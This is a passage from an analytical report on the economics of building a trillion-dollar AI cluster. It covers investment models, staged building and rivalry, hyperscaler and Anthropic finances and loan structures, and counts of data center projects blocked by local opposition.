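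GATE's research adjustment leaves out most of the second explanation, that users and rivals get much of the gain. It lowers the planner's perceived return on research into hardware and software, but the planner still counts all the benefits of the computers themselves. A firm counts only what it can charge. If it keeps a tenth of the value its cluster creates, the cluster must create about $2.7 trillion a year for the firm to collect $274 billion. The project could then be a terrible investment for its owner even if it were an excellent one for the world. The adjustment's weak effect therefore doesn't show that this problem is small.

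An economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI wrote that, apart from research spillovers, the planner's choice and the market's would coincide if markets were sufficiently complete, which roughly means that people can trade every future gain and insure every risk today. Firms building clusters can't do that. The reviewer suggested adding "wedges", effective taxes or subsidies that separate private returns from social ones, which could make the market's investment lower or higher than the planner's. Firms could invest too little because they ignore some of the benefits of AI research, or too much because they ignore some of its dangers or compete in a winner-take-all market.

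*GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out market power and competition between developers. It also has no prices, wages or interest rates, so it can't provide values for M or r in the firm's condition.

Other critics attack the assumptions about automation. In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of such rapid growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand. In the online version, Fradkin lowered the range of computing power over which automation happens from 55% to 40%, and the jump in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a parameter nobody knows had so much influence. Benzell chose the most pessimistic values the website allowed and still got 10% growth by 2030.

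Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who also reviewed the model, had the opposite complaint. Even its 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his median expectation, because in his view it largely left out AI systems that outperform people and speed up research.

Potlogea and Ho list other possible reasons for the gap, including conformism among investors and information that investors have but the model leaves out. They say they can't identify the main one. Their list also includes expected regulation of AI use and expected taxes on unusually high profits. Either expectation would reduce private incentives today, even if every local government approved the data center. A government could therefore hold back a cluster without refusing any approval, and in that case faster permitting wouldn't help.

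GATE makes a strong case that a trillion-dollar cluster could be worth building for society if AI automates a large part of human work, but it says much less about whether a particular company would build one.

### Investing in steps

A firm that is unsure of the return can begin with a smaller cluster and see what it earns. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) argues that investors will do this, increasing spending perhaps tenfold at a time and looking at the revenue from the resulting models before deciding whether to continue. Going step by step also lets engineers check that a training method still works at a larger scale. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

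The option to stop partway can greatly raise a project's expected profit. Suppose a $1 trillion cluster has a 50% chance of producing income with a present value of $2.5 trillion and otherwise produces nothing. If the firm builds it all at once, its expected profit is $250 billion. If the firm instead builds a $100 billion first stage, learns after two years whether the full cluster will succeed, and spends the other $900 billion only if it will, its expected profit rises to about $590 billion at a discount rate of 8%. Waiting delays the income, but that costs the firm much less on average than a 50% chance of losing $1 trillion.

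The drawback is that the results take longer to arrive as the investments grow. Epoch AI defines lead time here as the time from planning an AI project to putting the new model into use, and estimates it for each scale of investment by one developer:

| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
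| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. Accounting for the longer lead times delays this to about 2035.

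Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps, so a single one-year delay for each step would add less than two years, not five. Epoch AI gets the later date by letting the delays accumulate as the stock grows. Its forecast therefore depends a good deal on how often investors insist on seeing results before they continue. The forecast also covers everything one company uses, not just one connected cluster. Epoch AI noted that a developer could keep increasing its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips away from other work.

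Epoch AI is confident that lead times will slow growth, but not about how much. Investors might learn to predict revenue from tests of a model before anyone sells it, which would shorten the wait. Builders might also work faster, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have all the money. The article says that each tenfold step might add only four months instead of eight, although its forecast uses about a year.

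Permitting is one part of the lead time. American chip factories took about two and a half years to construct between 2010 and 2020, but environmental reviews under federal law averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Epoch AI expected reviews to matter less under the present government. Where reviews do delay a factory, faster approval would bring chips sooner and let investors learn sooner whether to pay for more, so the limits set by permits and by financing are partly linked.

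The predicted slowdown hasn't yet appeared in OpenAI's spending. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The forecast's 2.2-fold growth rate also came from yearly spending, so the two are reasonably comparable. Construction has been quick too. Colossus 2 was aiming to reach gigawatt scale in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026), and came close about 16 months after land clearing began, still faster than the two to three years in the table. But most of the forecast delay comes at hundreds of billions of dollars, where developers would need new chip factories, and one fast year at a smaller scale can't show whether investors will wait for results at that level of spending.

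### Spending to keep up with rivals

Waiting is much less attractive if a competitor doesn't wait. In the invented example above, if a rival takes half of the $2.5 trillion payoff while the firm studies the results of its first stage, the expected profit from going step by step falls from $590 billion to about $50 billion. Building everything at once is then the better choice if it keeps the rival out, because its expected profit is still $250 billion.

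Economists have studied such races since the 1970s, mostly for patents, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) applies the theory to AI developers. In a simple model, n identical firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. Each firm then does best by spending V(n − 1)/n². With two firms and a prize of $4 trillion, each spends $1 trillion. With five firms, each spends less, $640 billion, but the total rises from $2 trillion to $3.2 trillion.

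More competitors therefore mean more spending by the industry but less by each firm, so rivalry explains a trillion dollars of total investment better than it explains a single trillion-dollar cluster. Each firm is still acting rationally, because it expects to gain from its own bet, even though most firms lose and the industry spends more than it needs to. Benzell makes a similar point about GATE, whose planner trains each model once, while in reality several leading companies do much of the same work. He would divide GATE's training figures by five.

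Rivalry can also make a firm build a cluster that never increases its profit. Suppose the firm would lose $100 billion a year of existing profit if it stayed out while others built. A trillion-dollar cluster that protects this income needs to bring in only $174 billion of new income a year, instead of $274 billion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* describes the hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose large customers and its partnerships with AI developers. The paper adds that defensive spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns too little.

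*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans and Chatbots* (2026) models the returns to an AI system as rising exponentially with its skill. Firms in the model therefore invest as much as they can finance, and most of them lose money. The paper compares the likely result to a student loan crisis. If the model is right, the amount lenders will provide limits spending, and permit reform would add little once firms had borrowed all they could.

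Competition can have the opposite effect when it pushes prices down. *Power Couple?* (2026) finds that competition between developers can reduce the private return to making a model more capable and make developers more sensitive to energy costs. When margins are thin, delays matter more, and a firm may cancel a project over an expensive grid connection that a monopolist with large margins could ignore.

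The speed at which rivals catch up can also raise or lower investment. According to Epoch AI, models that run on a personal computer match the leading ones within less than a year, so a company can't stay ahead for long without building something better. This pressures firms to invest, but it shortens the time in which they can charge high prices for what they built. Fradkin guesses that firms' inability to keep the gains from research has a larger effect than racing, which would leave investment too low overall, but none of these economic models has evidence to settle the question.

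Rivalry also makes it harder to infer from firms' spending how much productivity growth they expect. The economist Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that one can work backward from firms' investment to the productivity gain that would justify it, but she warned that firms can make mistakes. If some firms invest only to defend what they already have, this calculation overstates the gain they expect.

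### One giant training run or many other uses

A firm that buys $1 trillion of chips can use them for a larger training run, for experiments that improve the next model, or to serve customers who pay immediately. The cost of training a model is fixed no matter how many customers it serves, but each answer takes additional computing power. A firm trying to make money spends each additional dollar on whichever use earns the most.

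OpenAI did not always choose the largest training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had used more than the one before it. The difference came from post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behavior after it has learned from a large body of general data.

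Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round numbers. GPT-4.5 might have used $200 million of computing power for the first stage and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, a model with a first stage costing $20 million and the same $2 million of post-training could perform equally well. Applying those methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, specialized data and time. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic's models were better than its own at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI judged GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

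Rivalry pushed OpenAI toward a smaller training run that it could finish sooner, but didn't reduce the company's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, while the final run for its main model shrank.

Final training runs take only a small part of such budgets. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that they accounted for about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development computing in 2024. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and other research. The estimate is approximate because it combines press reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own estimates for models released from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025. Epoch AI later found the same pattern at other developers. Greenblatt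 pointed out that GATE leaves out chips used for experiments, which he believed took more computing power than either training or work for customers.

A 10% share doesn't rule out a giant cluster. A company could use all of its chips together for five weeks of the year and use them for experiments and customers during the other 47. But it would have to pay extra for connections and sites that allow all the chips to work on one model. Most of the other work doesn't need those connections and sites, so the five weeks would have to justify the extra cost.

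Developers can also replace some training by letting a trained model work longer on each problem. *GATE* cites estimates that using ten to a hundred times more computing power per task can substitute for a tenfold larger training run. Developers then pay for the extra computing over time, and only on tasks that need it. But a model that is too weak for a task won't solve it however long it runs, and at high volume the extra computing per answer may cost more in total than training a better model.

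The move to smaller runs may also have been temporary. Post-training began as about 1% of total training computing power, so expanding it added little to the total at first. By one estimate, developers could increase it tenfold every four months, and it would soon use as much computing power as pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training computing power than GPT-4.5, unless suitable data or training tasks ran short.

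The economics still favors a trillion-dollar stock of chips over a trillion-dollar cluster. Chips that can be switched to serving paying customers keep some of their value if a training run disappoints, so a successful model doesn't have to earn as much. A stock of chips can also be spread across several sites, so a refused permit does less damage.

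## Company accounts and loans: is money running short?

Company accounts show how much investors have put into clusters so far, and loan terms show what return lenders wanted for the risk. Economic models can't establish how much investors will put into a cluster. Reported results are more reliable than capex guidance, which is a company's own forecast. Accountants audit an American company's annual accounts but give the quarterly ones only a lighter review, so the 2026 results below are unaudited, though a company is legally liable for what it files. OpenAI has published no accounts, so outsiders know about its finances only from its executives, press reports and estimates.

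### What the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, up from the about $640 billion they expected in January. These totals include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers, so not all of the money goes to AI.

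Figures for 2027 are less firm because they are forecasts and plans. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts to expect "meaningfully more" than this year's $220 billion, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centers in Tennessee, up from $88 billion of investment this year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. At $38 billion a gigawatt, $278 billion would pay for about 7 GW. No other plan in these accounts comes as close to a trillion-dollar cluster.

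Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its forecast in October, from $175 billion to $170 billion. It blamed late deliveries of data center capacity from other companies. In the third quarter it invested about $45 billion instead of the planned $50 billion and still had $18.6 billion in cash left over, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). The amount Microsoft couldn't spend on time is small, but it is direct evidence that something other than finance was holding up one of the biggest buyers.

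### Spending overtakes cash

Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for any investment. As long as capex stays below it, a company can build data centers without raising outside money. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the accounts of the same four companies plus Oracle, from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow was growing by 23% a year and capex by 70%, so the ratio of capex to cash flow was growing by about 38% a year (1.70 / 1.23). At that rate, companies that spent 72% of their cash flow on capex one year would spend all of it the next. On these trends, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at other dates gave results between the second and fourth quarters.

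They did cross. In the first nine months of 2026 the five companies spent $556.9 billion and brought in $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). That left them $14 billion short, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Capex had not exceeded their operating cash flow since 2011. The four companies without Oracle were $26 billion short in the third quarter alone, so the shortfall appeared about when Epoch AI had projected. For individual companies the projection was less accurate:

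| Company | Capex guidance for 2026 | Epoch AI's projected crossing | Cash left after capex, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | Mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | Early 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

Alphabet and Meta ran short of money earlier than projected, although a single quarter can be misleading. In that quarter, Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European Union fine and built up a stock of its own AI chips to sell.

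The companies covered much of the change by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over the nine months, which freed $68 billion. They can't free that much again, because only $13.6 billion of buybacks and $37 billion of dividends are left to cut. The rest has to come from savings, lenders or new shareholders. By June the five had raised $255 billion in debt and equity, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026).

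The gap will probably widen. In July, The Next Web (2026) reported Reuters figures in which the five companies' capex rises by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their operating cash flow rises by only about $340 billion. According to 王, the rating agency S&P expects six large companies, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow this year and next, and to recover only by 2029.

All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its life, even though the cash goes out at the start. A company that pays from its own cash flow can follow its own judgment, even if most investors think it is wrong. A company that borrows also has to persuade lenders, who collect interest and principal at best and get nothing extra if AI transforms the economy. Lenders therefore care much more about the chance of not being repaid than about how much AI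 might earn.

Shareholders might accept the hypothetical bet described earlier, an even chance of turning $1 trillion into $2.5 trillion or nothing. A lender who supplied the whole $1 trillion would have to collect $2 trillion in the good case just to break even on average, and no ordinary loan charges 100% interest. A project that risky needs shareholders' money, collateral that keeps its value, or a guarantee from someone else. Hyperscalers can mostly avoid the problem because, unlike AI developers, they have other businesses whose income can repay the loan.

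### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and owe

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue run rate, its recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion in August 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company plans to spend $50 billion on computing this year. It is therefore probably spending more on computing than it takes in.

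OpenAI's plans are much larger. Epoch AI reports an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW, the additional 10 GW or so would cost about $380 billion at $38 billion a gigawatt. The companies that OpenAI rents from, and their lenders, would initially provide most of that money.

Anthropic's finances are easier to check because the company filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in October. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Epoch AI put Anthropic's third-quarter spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, and figures in the filing lead to a similar estimate of about $9.8 billion. Computing costs for the first nine months were $14.4 billion, or 329%, higher than a year earlier,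 which implies a total of about $18.8 billion, and $8.95 billion of that was spent in the first half.

Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly than its computing costs in the third quarter, so each dollar of computing brought in about $1.73, down from $2.08 in the second quarter. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company mainly blamed computing capacity bought at short notice, which "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long contracts. It also booked $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation program. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, mostly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares rose in value.

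A company running out of money would not normally pay extra to get chips sooner. Anthropic says in its IPO filing that customers want more than it can supply, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). A company selling shares has good reason to say so, but rental prices support the claim. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly rent of AI chips had risen by about 30% this year.

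Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, only $2.4 billion of it to serve customers. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Customers pay several times what it costs to serve them, and work on future models uses up the surplus. In principle, Anthropic could slow that work whenever money got tight.

Anthropic has already committed $895.4 billion, substantially all of it for computing and infrastructure. Other reports give smaller totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) used an earlier version of the filing. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) cites a Reuters report, based on a confidential draft, of at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The totals cover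 different dates and kinds of commitments, so not all of the increase from $518 billion to $895 billion is new spending.

Hardly any of this appears as Anthropic's own capital expenditure. The company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Other companies buy the chips and construct the buildings, and they borrow against Anthropic's promise to pay rent.

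### How lenders put up $50 billion for one developer

In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan and concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of leading developers' computing power. Lenders arranged much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped, so they were relying on growth that had not yet happened.

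Separate loans finance the chips and the buildings. Lenders led by funds managed by the investment firm Apollo committed $34.5 billion for the chips. The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a special purpose vehicle (a company created for one transaction). It buys racks of Google's TPU chips, totaling more than a gigawatt, and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion scheduled for release by the summer of 2027, so the value of the equipment they could seize always roughly matches the amount they are owed.

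Broadcom, a supplier that earns more when Google's chips sell, provides a backstop. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for the racks to be sold. It then covers what is still missing on the protected debt, up to a reported $29 billion. The debt comes in three parts, or tranches:

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
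| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US Treasury bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

The extra 2.75 percentage points on the B tranche compensate lenders for bearing Anthropic's risk more directly. If B lenders wanted only the same average return as A2 lenders and expected to lose everything in a default, the yearly chance of default d would satisfy (1 − d) × 1.085 = 1.0575, which gives about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. Total loss is a reasonable assumption because B makes up only 13% of the debt and takes the losses first. If B lenders instead expected to recover half their money, the chance of default would be 5% a year, or 23% over five years.

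These figures are rough. Lenders also charge for uncertainty and for holding a loan that is hard to sell, so they probably think the risk is lower than these figures suggest. Only part of the gap is due to Broadcom's backstop, because A2 lenders also get their money back sooner. Epoch AI therefore treats 2.75 points as the most the backstop could be worth.

Even so, the gap is small compared with the cost of the chips. If the whole A2 tranche had carried 8.5% interest, equal yearly repayments over five years would have been about 8% higher, or some $430 million a year. Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on computing and could afford that. Lenders supplied $4.5 billion at 8.5% without Broadcom, but the rates don't show whether they would have supplied all $34.5 billion on those terms.

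Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to construct data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished buildings and passes the capacity on to Anthropic. Google promises to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. The debt averages $10.6 billion per gigawatt, about three quarters of Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of $14 billion per gigawatt for everything except computing hardware. It ranges from under $8 billion per gigawatt at Abernathy to more than $13 billion at River Bend and Meridian Arc.

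Lake Mariner, a 378-megawatt site, has the best-documented terms. The developer, TeraWulf, promises to finish the buildings, and Fluidstack then pays rent for at least ten years. If Fluidstack misses rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or else pay a lump sum toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Even with Google's support, the loan carries interest of 7.75%, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Epoch AI suggests that lenders were pricing in construction delays and the limits of Google's promise, which takes effect only when each lease begins. Chips can start earning soon after delivery, but a building earns nothing until it is finished. The interest rate on a data center loan therefore partly reflects construction risks, which could include trouble with permits or a late grid connection.

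### Would it work for a trillion dollars?

The case is good evidence that lenders will provide tens of billions of dollars in financing for a fast-growing developer. But it covers only one exceptional borrower, Anthropic, whose annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Case studies also leave out clusters that never found a lender.

The financing also depends heavily on suppliers. Of the nearly $50 billion, only the $4.5 billion B tranche, about 9%, had no support from Broadcom or Google. Both companies help because they profit from the deployment, but their sales also depend on demand for AI. If that demand collapsed, Anthropic would be most likely to default at the same time as its guarantors were losing business. A lender who treats Broadcom's promise as independent protection would therefore underestimate the risk.

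Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone describe the chip deal as the first in a program meant to support more than 20 GW for leading developers through 2028. On the same terms, 20 GW would require about $690 billion of debt and expose Broadcom to losses of up to $580 billion. Epoch AI expects a record of reliable payments to make later loans cheaper. If that happens, lenders may ask for smaller guarantees. If they don't, another guarantor, possibly a government, would have to step in.

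Later deals depend on suppliers even more. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Anthropic pays its chip rent by issuing notes to Broadcom. Interest on the notes compounds at 9% instead of being due in cash. If Anthropic used all $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion. Broadcom has to wait for its money under this arrangement, whereas in the earlier deal it only promised to pay if something went wrong. *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (UA.News, 2026) lists potential financing of another $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon.

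The November IPO was a harder test of investors' appetite because the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October. Anthropic had planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It sold 956 million at $83. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that the offering, together with $26 billion of private placements and the founders' sales, raised a record total of more than $107 billion.

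The company went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Some investors had recently valued it at roughly $2 trillion but cut that to $1.5 trillion within a week, Reuters reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Shareholders still invested, but they wanted a larger share of the company for their money. Suppliers took part here too, with Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers in the private placements.

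### Can revenue cover the promises?

Some people in the industry call capital the bottleneck. *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article in The Information, is based on a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three companies that rent out AI chips. The executives' claims are weaker than the headline. Charles Fisher, Lambda's finance chief, complained that lenders worry too much about how fast chips age and how few customers there are. But he also said the difficulty "can be less of a capital problem and more of a choreography problem", because customers appear faster than anyone can finish a data center.

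Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that markets will always have money for projects with investment-grade customers, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Nebius could borrow because Meta had promised to buy any chip capacity that Nebius failed to sell. These accounts suggest that customers whom lenders trust are scarce. That is still a limit set by private incentives, but it affects start-ups much more than hyperscalers.

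Stock investors were less enthusiastic in October. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% in a day after its results, the largest one-day fall in its history, and Amazon's also dropped. The Straits Times attributed the wider sell-off to unease about debt-financed AI investment, along with higher borrowing costs and rising bond yields. Share prices are only indirect evidence about loans, and slower growth in search advertising contributed to Alphabet's fall. But lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, and lenders can take them into account. Investors also distinguish between developers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported weaker demand for OpenAI shares after the company's heavy spending on computing.

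Sceptics worry mainly about repayment. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic has to pay for its computing capacity while its customers can leave at any time. So far, Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers spend roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But that growth came during a boom and doesn't guarantee that they will stay.

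Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) concludes that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. A rough calculation supports this. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. In the third quarter, Anthropic roughly broke even with $1.73 of revenue per dollar spent on computing. At that ratio, the five deals would require about $178 billion of revenue a year. Third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. It would reach $178 billion a year in less than eight months if it kept growing by 47% a quarter, or in two and a half years if it grew by 10% a quarter.

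Anthropic could survive a fairly long wait. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. With the money from the share sales, it could pay for those five deals for more than two years without any revenue. But it has other bills too, and a lasting slowdown would still be a danger.

Dubach estimates in *AI Capex Arms Race* that direct AI revenue covers only about 15% of the industry's AI capex. He cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion of annual revenue and earns perhaps $50–100 billion. The $50–100 billion figure is out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic alone take in over $100 billion a year at current rates. But capex has also grown, and their combined revenue is still about 15% of what the four largest hyperscalers will invest this year.

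That ratio compares one year's income with equipment that lasts several years. In Epoch AI's cost model, a data center must bring in about 22% of its up-front cost each year. If all of this year's roughly $730 billion of capex went to AI data centers, they would need to bring in about $163 billion a year. According to figures in 王, third-quarter cloud revenue at Amazon, Microsoft and Google was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier, or $157 billion at an annual rate. By that measure, the spending comes much closer to paying for itself.

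But the cloud figure makes the hyperscalers' finances look stronger than they are. It includes ordinary cloud services and Google's sales of its own chips, and it also has to cover staff and other costs. Some of it is rent from OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay partly with money from investors, including the hyperscalers themselves. If those investors lost confidence, the developers would lose funding and the hyperscalers would lose some of their cloud revenue.

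AI investment may be a bubble, in the sense that investors are paying for growth that won't come. If so, large clusters would be easier to fund while the bubble lasted, because investors who overestimate returns fund projects that better-informed investors would refuse, as many did with railways and telecom networks. Funding would then suddenly become harder to get. A cluster that takes four years to build needs funding throughout, and lenders who release money in stages can stop halfway.

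### Running out of other companies' chips

So far the leading developers have grown faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, tripled in 2025. OpenAI could do this because it started with a small share. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, out of 12 to 16 million in operation worldwide, or roughly 10–15%. With Anthropic included, the share was 15–20%. The five developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world total.

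A developer with a small share of the world's computing power can grow by outbidding other users for chips that exist or are on order, but not indefinitely. If two companies together start with 20% of the total and quadruple their computing power each year while the total triples, their share grows by a third annually. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five. At the same rates, five developers that started with nearly half would have almost all the world's computing power in two and a half years, around the middle of 2028.

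After that, the leaders can grow only as fast as the world makes new chips. To keep quadrupling their computing power each year, they would need the industry to install four times as much as the year before. Epoch AI says AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so spending would have to roughly triple each year (4 / 1.3). In 2025, newly installed computing power grew 2.7-fold while hyperscaler capex grew 70%, which suggests 1.6 times as much computing per dollar. At that rate, spending would have to grow only 2.5-fold a year.

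Either way it would have to more than double every year. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, $1 trillion in 2027 would become $2.5 trillion in 2028, $6.3 trillion in 2029 and nearly $16 trillion in 2030, roughly 15% of the world's present output. Lenders could not supply that from ordinary savings, which is why Epoch AI's condition is that AI must first speed up economic growth.

Anthropic's computing bill has been growing fourfold a year and is now close to $40 billion annually. If it kept growing at that pace for two more years, it would reach about $640 billion, more than half of Bank of America's estimate for all hyperscaler capital spending in 2027.

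The share argument limits how long fast growth can last, but a trillion-dollar cluster doesn't need growth to last that long. If annual AI capex stayed at the $1.3 trillion that 王 gives as the industry's expectation for 2027, a trillion-dollar cluster built over three years would take about a quarter of that spending. The world could finance it without any economic transformation, but a single buyer would have to persuade investors to concentrate that much money on one project. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments is nearly as large, but it covers many sites and several suppliers, and some payments aren't due until the 2040s.

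## Counts of blocked projects, moratoriums and local opposition

A developer with funding still needs a place that will accept its data center, and fewer places in the United States now do. Town councils and county boards have refused projects or passed moratoriums, which are temporary bans on new approvals, and the governors of Texas and New York have ordered statewide pauses. Several organizations count the projects stopped as a result, and put their total value at tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. These counts are the most direct evidence that government barriers hold back construction.

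### Who counts, and what they count

Data Center Watch, a tracker maintained by an analyst at 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It found at least 48 in 2025, worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That sum includes only projects with publicly disclosed values, according to the tracker's *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE*. Its *Q1 2026* reported at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* gave a higher figure, $98 billion, for the same quarter a year earlier, so the tracker's totals have not grown steadily.

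The news site Heatmap counts only cancellations. Its data service, Heatmap Pro, continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported in October that developers had canceled at least $260 billion of projects in 2026 after sustained local opposition. About half of that total was canceled in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025.

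Another tracker, Relae, found only half as much for the same quarter. It counted 16 canceled projects worth $64 billion, up from seven projects a year earlier, according to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Both trackers show cancellations rising, but one must be missing many projects or valuing them very differently. The consultancy Carbon Direct looked only at AI sites. Its *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (2026) covers 46 that developers had canceled, stalled or withdrawn, with more than $170 billion of announced investment.

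| Publisher | Period | Projects | Announced value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | At least 48 | At least $156 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | First quarter of 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| Data Center Watch | Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
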